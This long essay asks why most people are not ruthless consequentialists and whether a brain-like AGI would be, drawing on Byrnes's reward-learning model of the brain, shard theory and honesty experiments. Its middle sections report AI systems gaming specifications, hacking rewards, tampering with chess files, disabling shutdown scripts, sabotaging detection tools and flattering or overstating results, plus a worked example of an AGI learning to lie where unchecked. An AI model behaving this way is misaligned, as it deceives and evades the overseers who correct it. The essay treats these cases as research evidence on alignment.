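# Why most people are not ruthless consequentialists, and whether a brain-like AGI would be

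## The question and the terms it needs

A customer paying for lunch hands over an extra ten-dollar bill because two have stuck together. The cashier notices as he turns to leave. No camera covers the register, and the customer would probably never notice if she kept the money. She calls him back and returns the bill.

Restraint of this kind means passing up an action that would serve one's goals because it would harm, deceive or break a rule. People seldom ask where it comes from because it is so ordinary. It is puzzling, though, because the brain appears to learn partly by reinforcement, using a model of the world to plan toward reward, and artificial agents that learn this way tend to take any route to reward. Some AI safety researchers expect future AI to work on the brain's principles, and they want to know whether it would also have human restraint. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned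 AI safety researcher, raises the problem for others who, like him, think alignment is hard in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He expects powerful AI to be ruthless, so he needs to explain why people mostly are not. He finds the usual answers, such as the idea that humans are not smart or reflective enough, wrong or too vague.

### What a ruthless consequentialist is

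A ruthless consequentialist is an agent that chooses actions only by their predicted effect on its own goals and gives no weight to honesty, rules or other people's welfare for their own sake. It may still tell the truth and keep every contract when that advances its goals. At the register, it would return the bill if the customer looked likely to check his wallet. Byrnes prefers the phrase "ruthless sociopath", which he applies in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) to a future artificial superintelligence that lies, cheats and steals whenever it gains by doing so. An agent can be ruthless and still plan badly.

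A ruthless consequentialist differs from someone who believes in consequentialist ethics, who holds that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone it affects. If she gives a tenth of her salary to malaria prevention, she is counting the welfare of strangers directly. Ruthlessness also differs from selfishness, which concerns the goals a person has. A man who never helps a neighbor move house may still be unable to bring himself to steal from one. A fundraiser who forges signatures to get a cathedral finished is ruthless in pursuing a goal that brings him nothing. Violence is a kind of act, and often a stupid one. A drinker who breaks a stranger's jaw over an insult and goes to prison for it has served no goal of his own, and a ruthless consequentialist would have let the insult pass.

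Psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion and lack of guilt, often with impulsiveness, comes closest to the definition above. Many forum authors, including Byrnes, call it "sociopathy". The callousness fits the definition, but the impulsiveness doesn't, since a psychopath who takes a car for an evening's fun and loses a good job over it is not choosing actions by their predicted results.

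### Learning from reward with a model of the world

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from signals that mark outcomes as good or bad. Planning is working out what actions would lead to before taking them. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines its subject as the combination of the two. The example of a four-year-old and a cookie jar on a high shelf can illustrate both parts.

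The reward function is the part of the learning system that issues the signals. In the child, it marks sugar on the tongue as good and a scolding as bad, and it contains nothing about jars or shelves. A reward function can be very simple. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The program learns all of its intricate strategy from that signal.

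The child also builds a world model, a stock of expectations about what leads to what. She learns that chairs slide, that standing on one brings the shelf within reach, and that a parent in the kitchen turns around at a noise. She can pick up most of this without any reward, by predicting what comes next and correcting herself when she is wrong. The 2026 paper *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* counts something as a world model if it predicts the consequences of actions well enough to improve the agent's choices.

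Most moments in a plan bring no reward, so the learner needs value estimates, which are predictions of how much reward will follow from a given situation. The cookie jar has no taste, but it has come before so many cookies that the sight of it now seems good in itself. A learned idea that seems good in itself is a desire. Money is the obvious example for adults, since nobody is born wanting it. An innate drive, by contrast, is a built-in source of reward or punishment, such as pain, hunger or the pleasure of being liked.

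To plan, the child uses her model to predict where an action will lead and judges the value of that outcome. She imagines dragging the chair across the floor while her father is cooking, foresees a scolding, and dislikes the idea. She then imagines doing it after he has gone upstairs, and the idea looks good, so she waits. Researchers call this decision-time planning, as distinct from background planning, in which the agent improves its habits by using imagined episodes as extra practice. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that decision-time planning adapts at once to a new goal and improves with more computation, but that errors in the model enter afresh at every step. Decision-time planning also lets an agent find a way of cheating that it has never tried and that nobody has ever rewarded.

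Then she acts, and the outcome updates what she has learned. The learner compares what happened with what it expected and shifts its estimate by a fraction of the difference. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (reward received + value of the new situation − old estimate)

Here a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the child values the jar at 8, then finds it empty and expects no further reward. The prediction error is 0 + 0 − 8 = −8. With a learning rate of one quarter, the jar's value drops from 8 to 6. Her world model also changes, because she now knows the jar can be empty.

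Honesty plays no part in this loop. The child treated the scolding as one more event to avoid, and avoided it by waiting until the witness had gone upstairs. This is a small example of why Byrnes expects such learners to be ruthless unless something in the reward function prevents it.

### Where the parts sit in the brain

Byrnes maps these parts onto anatomy in an online series, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which he last revised in January 2026. In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume begins life producing signals of no use to the organism and becomes useful only through learning. He includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the cerebellum and the amygdala. He thinks the content comes from experience but the genes supply the learning rules and the large-scale wiring, so this is not a blank-slate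 theory.

The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls the part that learns the Learning Subsystem and the mostly hardwired part the Steering Subsystem. The world model, value estimates and planning belong to the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem holds the species' instincts, such as the mouse brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects straight to one for running away. It also supplies the reward signals. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human brainstem might send reward for high social status and a squirrel's for burying nuts in the fall, so broadly similar learning machinery ends up with very different skills.

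This division means that the genome cannot attach a reward or punishment to the cashier's idea of a short-changed customer, because nothing in the genome fixes which neurons will come to represent that idea. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes in activity from the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one particular Steering Subsystem signal, such as the one for crying or for goosebumps. After enough learning, a thought alone can set off an innate reaction. An essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk describes a scientist who feels ashamed after blundering in front of a colleague he admires, even though no inborn circuit can represent "colleague".

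Neuroscientists accept some of these claims much more readily than others. The link to reinforcement learning has good support. The Asterisk essay recounts that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely tracks the prediction error in the update rule above. Few dispute that the hypothalamus and brainstem regulate hunger, thirst, sleep and reproduction. Chen and Macosko cite rodent experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells in these regions produced thirst, itch or nausea. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has also found evidence for social motives, identifying hypothalamic circuits in mice that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company.

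Byrnes expects researchers to disagree about the claim that the entire cortex learns from scratch. He counts Randall O'Reilly and other connectionist modelers as likely allies. He expects opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution gave the mind specialized modules. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never considered the question. As part of his evidence, he cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond. He concedes that infant studies are hard to interpret, since even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

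Byrnes does not claim that the general two-part division is original, and others, such as the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, have drawn a similar line between an "old" and a "new" brain. His own proposals concern where the line falls, how the Thought Assessors work and which circuits produce the social instincts. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

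The best anatomical support for this division comes from Chen and Macosko, who adopt it. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly contain very large numbers of relatively few types. We would expect this pattern if the deep regions hold many separate inborn instructions and the others hold a few general learning algorithms. But Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation, though the cell counts may be. The counts are also compatible with his opponents' view, because a cortex full of inborn modules could consist of the same few cell types wired differently from place to place.

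The problem of restraint does not depend on settling this. It arises if people learn from reward, plan with a model and find some things innately rewarding. If Pinker is right about the cortex, inborn scruples might also be found there, but we would still need to explain how they work.

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that gets its abilities from the same learning and planning principles as the human brain, though not necessarily with human drives. Its developers would write or train the reward function. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes says they might reward a growing company bank balance, for example, and he points to high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that general intelligence does not require the usual social instincts. Large language models, by contrast, are pretrained by imitative learning, which means training a system to output what a human would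 output in the same situation. Many AI researchers believe that models of this type will be enough for general intelligence. If they are right, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little bearing on AI safety, as the Asterisk essay grants.

### When breaking a rule pays

A simple inequality makes it easier to compare explanations of restraint. An agent breaks a rule when

G > p(L + F) + c

G is the gain from breaking it, and p is the chance that someone finds out. L is the punishment that follows discovery, and F is the future cooperation the agent loses because others no longer trust it. The felt cost, c, is the displeasure the agent gets from the act itself. L and F are inside the parentheses because they occur only if someone finds out, while c is outside because the agent feels it either way.

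For the cashier, G is 10, the value of the extra bill. Suppose p is 0.1, since the customer might count his money and come back. Suppose also that L is 20, for a fine, and F is 50, for the shifts her manager would stop offering her. If she is a ruthless consequentialist, c is 0, so her expected loss is 0.1 × (20 + 50) = 7. This is less than 10, so she keeps the bill. If her felt cost c is 4 instead, the right-hand side rises to 11 and she hands the bill back, even though her manager and the odds of discovery are the same.

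Next, suppose she gains power by buying the restaurant and keeping the books herself, so p falls to 0.01 and the expected loss falls to 0.7. Adding her felt cost of 4 gives 4.7, so she now keeps the bill, although her scruples haven't changed. Only a felt cost above 9.3 would stop her. The example understates the effect, because an owner also has less to fear from punishment and depends less on any one person's goodwill, so L and F would fall along with p. As those terms approach zero, the condition reduces to G > c.

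So good behavior is weak evidence of good motives. If c is 0 and the penalties are the original ones, the cashier stays honest whenever p is above one in seven, and an onlooker could not tell her from a cashier with a conscience.

The inequality simplifies a good deal. The agent acts on its own estimate of p, which may be far off. The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 as equivalent to a certain loss of 7, though a nervous person would not. It also gives every scruple a finite weight, though some people would never consider certain acts at all.

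Five explanations of human restraint are in play, and they concern different terms:

- **Lack of opportunity.** Most people rarely meet a chance to do harm that is both profitable and safe, so G is usually small, or p and L are large.
- **Dependence on other people.** Anyone who will need employers, customers and friends next year has a great deal of future cooperation to lose, which makes F large.
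- **Short planning horizons.** People do not look far enough ahead for a scheme that pays off in ten years to seem worth the trouble, so a distant G counts for little (F lies in the future too, so a short horizon can also weaken a reason to behave).
- **Innate social drives.** People have built-in responses to how others feel and what others think of them, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and these raise c.
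- **Internalized cultural norms.** People absorb social rules from those around them and come to follow them for their own sake, even unobserved, and this raises c as well.

Opportunity, dependence and short horizons could all influence how an agent behaves even if its felt cost is zero. A town of ruthless consequentialists might behave decently for those reasons, because cheating seldom benefited them or seldom seemed to. Strictly speaking, they would not be showing restraint, since they would not be giving up anything they expected to gain from. Social drives and norms, by contrast, change what the agent cares about, and a person with a felt cost above zero is no longer a ruthless consequentialist.

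Three tests help decide among the five explanations. One is whether the explanation accounts for restraint when nobody is watching. When p is close to zero, L and F barely matter, so unless the cashier overestimates the risk, she must be holding back because G is small or because the act would feel bad to her.

Another test is whether restraint fails in people who lack the factor. If social drives cause restraint, people with weak social drives should cheat more when they would benefit, which makes psychopathy an important source of evidence. But such comparisons seldom isolate one factor. Psychopathy often comes with impulsiveness, which would produce some of the same misconduct by itself.

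It also matters whether the factor would survive a large gain in power. Human evidence on this comes mostly from people who rose to positions where others could no longer punish or refuse them. This may be the most important test for a brain-like AGI, because an explanation can be entirely right about people and still fail it. For example, dependence on others might be what keeps most cashiers honest, but it would not restrain a machine that needs nobody's cooperation.

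## Why a learner built like the brain is expected to be ruthless

Byrnes sets out his case for expecting a brain-like AGI to be ruthless in several posts, chiefly *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* and *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026). It has four premises:

1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences cannot be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. Only two explanations are known to work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfill them.
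2. Brains do not imitate in the way language models do. People copy others only when they want to, so a brain-like AGI would get its abilities from search.
3. Search settles on whatever action best serves the objective, by any means available.
4. Unless the reward function contains something social, other people are only part of the environment, to be used or worked around like any other mechanism.

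Byrnes counts humans as learners of this dangerous type because he thinks their brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search. He attributes their decency to an unusual reward function. Decent people are therefore not a counterexample by themselves, but they would be if their decency came from something else, such as general intelligence or just watching other people behave well.

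### Why watching others creates no wish to copy them

When Byrnes claims that brains do not imitate, he means that they lack a mechanism language models have in pretraining, though children do copy adults all the time. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its prediction then serves as its output. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

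A brain has no simple rule for converting predictions into actions. Predicting what a friend will say next means predicting incoming sound, while speaking means sending commands to one's own larynx. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks that some reward, perhaps an unconscious one, always motivates it. For example, a boy may ask for a skateboard after his hero takes up skateboarding, but he is less likely to want one if a classmate he despises takes it up.

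In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes asks the reader to imagine someone with no innate social drives watching a man named Ahmed stand in a queue. The onlooker learns that people in this queue get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds their being there. He can also work out what Ahmed wants and believes. All of this is information about how the world works, and it gives him a reason to join the queue only if he already likes ice cream. If he does, and he sees a way to cut to the front without trouble, Ahmed's patience gives him no reason to wait.

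Understanding other minds would not make such a learner less ruthless, because hunters also use their understanding of an animal to kill it. Most people would do more than learn from Ahmed. They might feel sorry for him if he looked sad, or decide that only losers buy ice cream at that window, and either reaction would pull them toward or away from doing the same. Byrnes attributes this pull to innate social drives, and thinks people mistake it for a natural part of learning because almost everyone they know has it.

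Quintin Pope, a much more optimistic alignment researcher, describes the brain differently. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he writes that brains and leading AI systems work on similar principles, with a model of the environment trained mostly by prediction and a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. If so, a brain-like AGI might be closer to a language model than Byrnes allows. But Pope's comparison is about how each system learns what to expect, and it doesn't explain how a brain gets from there to learning what to do, which is the subject of Byrnes's point about the larynx. Evolution could have made it rewarding for infants to match what others do, but that would be a social term in the reward function, which Byrnes's argument already allows for.

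### From "it is bad to lie" to "it is bad to get caught lying"

Suppose developers want an honest AGI, so they write a reward function that subtracts 10 points whenever a supervisor catches the AGI lying. Suppose also that each lie makes some task easier, which gains the AGI 3 points, and that the supervisor checks 40 percent of the AGI's statements and catches every lie among them.

Early on, the AGI's world model is too crude to tell which statements the supervisor will check. Its average result from lying is 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so it learns that lying is bad and mostly tells the truth, which pleases the developers. As its model improves, it notices that the supervisor checks financial figures and ignores travel schedules. It now estimates separately that lying about financial figures is worth 3 − 10 = −7 and lying about travel is worth +3. The reward function has not changed, but the AGI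 has learned that getting caught is bad and that lying is otherwise useful.

This is what Byrnes means when he calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". The developers used a behaviorist reward function, which depends only on outward actions and events and not on what the agent is thinking, so it gives an undetected lie the same reward as an honest statement. In the inequality for breaking a rule, the penalty of 10 is part of L, the punishment that follows discovery, which is multiplied by p. The developers had hoped to raise c, which is how bad the lie itself feels.

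Other well-meant objectives go wrong in the same way. If the reward depends on a person's happiness, forcibly drugging that person becomes a candidate plan. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* points out that if the reward depends on a supervisor pressing an "approve" button, being helpful would earn presses, but so would kidnapping the supervisor's children.

Byrnes thinks replacing the supervisor with a trained AI judge would not solve the problem. He imagines paying a resourceful woman for years to get high scores from a language model acting as judge, and expects she would become an expert at tricking it.

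The example depends on the AGI telling some unchecked lies, or at least being willing to consider them. An agent that disliked lying enough early on might never learn that lying about travel benefits it. Shard theory emphasizes this possibility.

### What trained agents have done

Most of the direct evidence that search will use any available means comes from specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps a long list of cases. In one, which Lehman and colleagues described in 2018, a graduate student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program won by playing moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. In another case, a program called PlayFun avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

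These cases come from an earlier period of AI, and the programs knew nothing about people. They show that a search can find moves that look hostile without any hostile intent, but not how often this happens, because a list of failures leaves out the runs that went as planned. The programmers could also patch each loophole and start again, and many of their agents ended up doing useful work. Byrnes accepts this, but he doubts that patching would work on an agent that could foresee the patch and avoid it.

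More recent studies look at language models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, often using an automatic checker that rewards code for passing its tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a checker during training and is rewarded for it. A discussion in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* distinguishes this from specification gaming by a finished model, using as its example a 2025 Palisade Research paper, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Palisade told models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models tampered with the game files instead of continuing to play. The paper does not claim to show reward hacking, since it did not examine how the models came to do this.

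In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organization METR reported how often models exploited the scoring on automatically scored software and research tasks. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 percent, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the gap arose at least partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. The model seemed to understand what people wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one such trick was in line with the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

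In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had a pretrained model read documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

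A further result weakens this apparently strong support for Byrnes. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Such a label should not change the behavior of a model that purely sought reward. More likely, the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways, and acted accordingly. Some of the apparent ruthlessness from reinforcement may therefore be imitation of human villains.

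Evidence on power-seeking is similarly ambiguous. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off, so safety researchers expect capable agents to resist shutdown. Palisade tested this in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025) by giving models a series of math problems and warning them partway through that a script would soon shut down their computer. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 disabled the script. When Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs. Those 7 runs are hard to excuse, but the large drop suggests that in most of the runs without that instruction, o3 was trying to finish the task it thought it had, not protect itself against its users.

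Byrnes's *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) classifies the misbehavior of language models by the training signal that produces it. The table follows this classification.

| What the training rewards or copies | Typical misbehavior | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by humans | The whole range of human vices | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife |
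| Approval from human raters | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic checker | Ruthless pursuit of the literal target | An OpenAI model's hacking of the AI company Hugging Face |
| Approval from another AI model | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Models overstating their success on hard tasks |

Byrnes warns that he is relying on other people's reports and is not a heavy user of these models. Even so, the pattern is what his argument predicts, since the models seem to misbehave in the ways that training rewards. However, they all began by imitating humans, so they do not show what reinforcement alone would produce. The old game-playing programs did not learn from human text, though they had no people to deceive. There is good evidence that search will use any means, but only indirect evidence that it would lead an agent that understands people to treat them callously.

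### Whether imitation and search are the only sources of ability

Recent AI results test the argument's first premise more severely than its others. Readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked how Byrnes could know that there are only two explanations for impressive achievements. One answer in the thread was that people have thought about this for decades and found only two methods that work. That is a reasonable basis for a bet, but it does not rule out a third method or a mixture of the two.

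Byrnes firmly classes today's language models as imitators. He illustrates this with a hard mathematical proof and figures that he admits are partly invented. The probability of producing the proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained model, 0.1 percent for a pretrained model, and 30 percent for a model that has also had reinforcement learning. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first figure and the last, or 95 percent, which is a little less than the 99 percent he attributes to imitation.

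The remaining steps matter more than this suggests. In a discussion under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If the pretrained model gets each step right 10 percent of the time, it will solve the problem on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises that to 95 percent per step, the model will succeed in about 36 percent of attempts. Byrnes says this would not be a new route to a solution, because the pretrained model could already get each step right some of the time. He is responding to NVIDIA's ProRL paper, which he says he only skimmed, and which reported that reinforcement learning can find routes entirely absent from the pretrained model.

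Whatever one calls it, the model could never solve the problem before and now solves it a third of the time. Measuring how much information reinforcement adds can also understate its effect on motives. One commenter on the post pointed out that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has no bearing on safety, whereas a model's goals might take very little information to specify. Reinforcement could then largely determine a model's goals while adding little to its knowledge. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals as well. A model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has absorbed something close to a goal from human text.

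In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on the resolution of the Jacobian conjecture in July. In October an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of a method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. No human had written down the answer, so the model went beyond its human data in the ordinary sense.

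We can't tell from a finished proof which stage of training made it possible. Anthropic has described the method in more detail for another result, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis. An employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and made thousands of numerical checks.

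The model proposed ideas, tested them and dropped the ones that failed, which is search by any reasonable definition. But the ideas came from a system that had learned a great deal of human mathematics, and without that background the search would have had no sensible starting point. The two sources of ability worked together, which is easy to miss when Byrnes presents them as alternatives. The account does not show how much of the model's skill at searching came from reinforcement.

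Results like these are consistent with Byrnes's view, because he sets a harder test. He asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would develop new sciences as humanity did. He thinks today's kind of model never could. He compares them with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of chess and go in training runs of 72 hours. In the summer of 2026, he wrote that mathematicians could absorb the new AI results quickly because the results relied on concepts mathematicians already had.

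Events in the autumn partly supported him on that point. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Brown also said that attempts on other major problems had not yet succeeded, but AI then helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

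Byrnes's claim that models relying on imitation will never get "way beyond" human data is now hard to defend, unless "way beyond" means founding whole new fields. If reinforcement contributed more to language models' abilities than he thought, his worry about ruthlessness applies to them sooner. A brain-like AGI would have no pretraining on human behavior, so its abilities would have to come from search, however language models get theirs.

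One alternative that the AI results make more plausible is an AGI that uses powerful search to pursue motives absorbed from humans. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thinks this is more likely than not for AGI based on language models, provided that developers keep training the model's character as it learns. Byrnes answers that open-ended learning needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and he thinks that the more a model learns by that standard, the more its original niceness gets diluted. Humans have built entire sciences without becoming ruthless, which supports the commenter's view. But the human reward function keeps providing social signals throughout life, whereas a language model's pretraining ends.

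### Shard theory

Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain how reward produces values. Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it, and that a learner need not want reward itself. According to the theory, the learner develops a collection of values, called shards, each active in situations like those that formed it. A woman might care about fairness when she referees a children's football match but hardly think of it when she bids for a house.

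Pope's example is ice cream, which people come to want by eating it, much as the child came to value the cookie jar. Someone who had never tasted it would not want it, however much reward eating it would bring. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he admits this is hard because modern systems often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows. He also argues that no upbringing could produce a person who cared only about one narrow goal, such as duplicating a strawberry, so he sees little reason to plan for an AI that does.

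Byrnes accepts that learners do not end up as perfect maximizers of reward, but not that this makes them safe. An agent can make mistakes, hold inconsistent preferences and want things its reward function does not cover, and still be ruthless because it has no concern for people. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he remarks that an AGI devoted to a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be just as dangerous as one devoted to paperclips alone.

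He also considers an AI that happens to be nice at first and gets rewarded for it. If the reward arrives when the supervisor smiles, he expects the AI to end up wanting smiles rather than wanting to be nice. A smile is an easier concept to learn than niceness, occurs closer in time to the reward, and accompanies it more reliably. He suspects that he and the shard theorists often talk past each other because much of their discussion concerns learners that do not plan.

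Their best case involves actions that a learner never tries. In the example of the lying AGI, lying in general had a value of −1 early on. If the AGI avoids all lies during that period, it never collects the 3 points for an unchecked lie, so nothing corrects its dislike of lying. Byrnes recognizes this effect and calls it deliberate incomplete exploration. People do it when they refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. An AGI that came to value honesty early might likewise avoid lying so that it keeps valuing honesty.

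A learned value of honesty, however, would have to form early and be strong enough to outweigh every tempting exception that a good planner could foresee. A single successful lie would begin to weaken it. If the learner's estimate of the value of lying is −1 and an unchecked lie brings a reward of 3, a learning rate of one quarter moves the estimate to −1 + ¼ × (3 + 1) = 0. People do keep such values, and shard theorists rightly use people as their main example. But people also receive social rewards that keep renewing the value of honesty, so we cannot infer from their example whether it would last without those rewards. Shard theory plausibly explains how values grow from reward, but a learner would still need a reward from which concern for others could grow.

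### Agents that do not maximize

Others object that a useful agent need not be a maximizer. Byrnes largely agrees. He distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after an action is over from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. Wanting to be a good friend is a preference of the second kind, and a person may use all her intelligence to satisfy it. Byrnes sees no reason why a superintelligence could not have such preferences too, a view he calls "impure consequentialism".

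*Foom & Doom 2* considers three reasons to expect pure consequentialism. The first is that pure consequentialists would outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that the mathematician John von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist, yet an AI equal to a million sped-up copies of him could prevent any rival from arising. The second is that an AI reflecting on its own preferences would discard those that are not about outcomes, which Byrnes considers probably wrong or at least overstated. The third, the only one he takes seriously, is that training favors whatever earns the most reward, which at the limit means an agent that cares about nothing else. He thinks this danger is real for the behaviorist reward functions that developers normally use, but that a different type might avoid it.

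An AI might also have no long-term goals, in which case it would not scheme. Byrnes expects developers to treat this as a defect and keep working until they fix it, because the most valuable projects need an agent that plans toward a distant result. He notes that the moon landing would not have happened unless people had explicitly wanted it. This forecast about what companies will pay for could be wrong if they find agents without long-term goals profitable enough, or if governments ban agents that have them.

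The objection is right only that competence alone does not make an agent ruthless. A very capable agent can still feel some aversion to acting ruthlessly. But giving up maximization does not by itself strengthen that aversion. An agent that settles for the first good enough plan it finds may well choose one that involves fraud.

### Whether people are ruthless after all

Some readers doubt the premise that most people are not ruthless. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* writes that most of history "looks suffused with ruthless sociopathy" and that smarter people are only slightly nicer, and even that is arguable. The commenter suspects that Byrnes's readers find human kindness natural because they have led sheltered lives. Another participant replies that this would be good news, because if most people are basically ruthless, then laws and norms restrain them remarkably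 well and might do the same for AI. The answer in the thread is that laws barely restrain human sociopaths, and that a sufficiently intelligent AGI could easily get around them.

Such crimes did happen, but a mob that burns down a neighbor's shop is usually no more calculating than the drinker who broke a stranger's jaw. A soldier who shoots prisoners on orders and later dies defending his regiment's flag is not pursuing his own goals in either case. People like these act out of hatred, loyalty or obedience. Their crimes show that people's concern for others can be narrow and their norms vicious. An agent that cared only about results would have avoided some of those crimes and committed others that these people never thought of.

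The objection is stronger when applied to people who behave well only while they have to. A later reply in the same thread grants that most humans are not ruthless sociopaths, but adds that even ordinary people are often ruthless when they can get away with it, especially if they hold a lot of power. On this view, the cashier who returns ten dollars might keep ten million if given the chance. Byrnes's conclusion about AI would still hold if that were true. People who turn ruthless once they are safe, despite having social drives, would give us even less reason to trust a powerful AGI that has none. But much of human decency would then be explained by a lack of safe, profitable opportunities to do harm.

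## Lack of opportunity

The simplest explanation of decent behavior is that most people rarely get a good chance to gain by behaving badly. A hotel night porter could steal a guest's umbrella, but it is worth little, the guest will ask for it in the morning, and the manager can fire the porter.

Three obstacles keep him in line, and each corresponds to a term in the inequality for breaking a rule. He has little to gain (G), someone would probably find out (p), and he lacks the power to escape punishment (L). People often face one of these obstacles without the others. A payroll clerk could move a fortune into her own account, but the auditors come every spring. A landowner whose cousin is the judge can take a tenant's hay in broad daylight, but the tenant has nothing except hay. (Losing other people's cooperation, F, is a separate deterrent.)

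If lack of opportunity explained all restraint, people would turn ruthless as soon as all three obstacles disappeared. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells a story in which this happens. A shepherd who serves the king of Lydia, traditionally called Gyges, finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting toward his palm. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. The shepherd has a whole kingdom to gain, witnesses can't identify him while he is invisible, and nobody can punish him once he is king.

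Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man, and claims that both men would behave alike. This implies that the felt cost c is close to zero for everyone, and that what people call conscience is fear of the consequences. He offers no evidence apart from the story, and he wants Socrates to refute the claim. Researchers can approximate the ring by paying people for lies that nobody could ever prove.

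### Lies that nobody can prove

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi devised the best-known test. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and collects, say, a dollar per spot. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied. But honest reports from a large group would average about 3.5, while a group of ruthless consequentialists would all report a six.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. About half were students, and the others included bankers and nuns. It compared results from dice, coins and urns on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a die roll paying a dollar per spot, that is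 $3.50 + 0.234 × $2.50 = $4.09 per person, while a ruthless group would have earned $6 each.

The small stakes don't explain this, because saying "six" takes no more effort than saying "three", so an agent that didn't mind lying would do it for a cent. People also don't seem to have needed time to spot the opportunity, since those who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times in some studies, claimed less on average.

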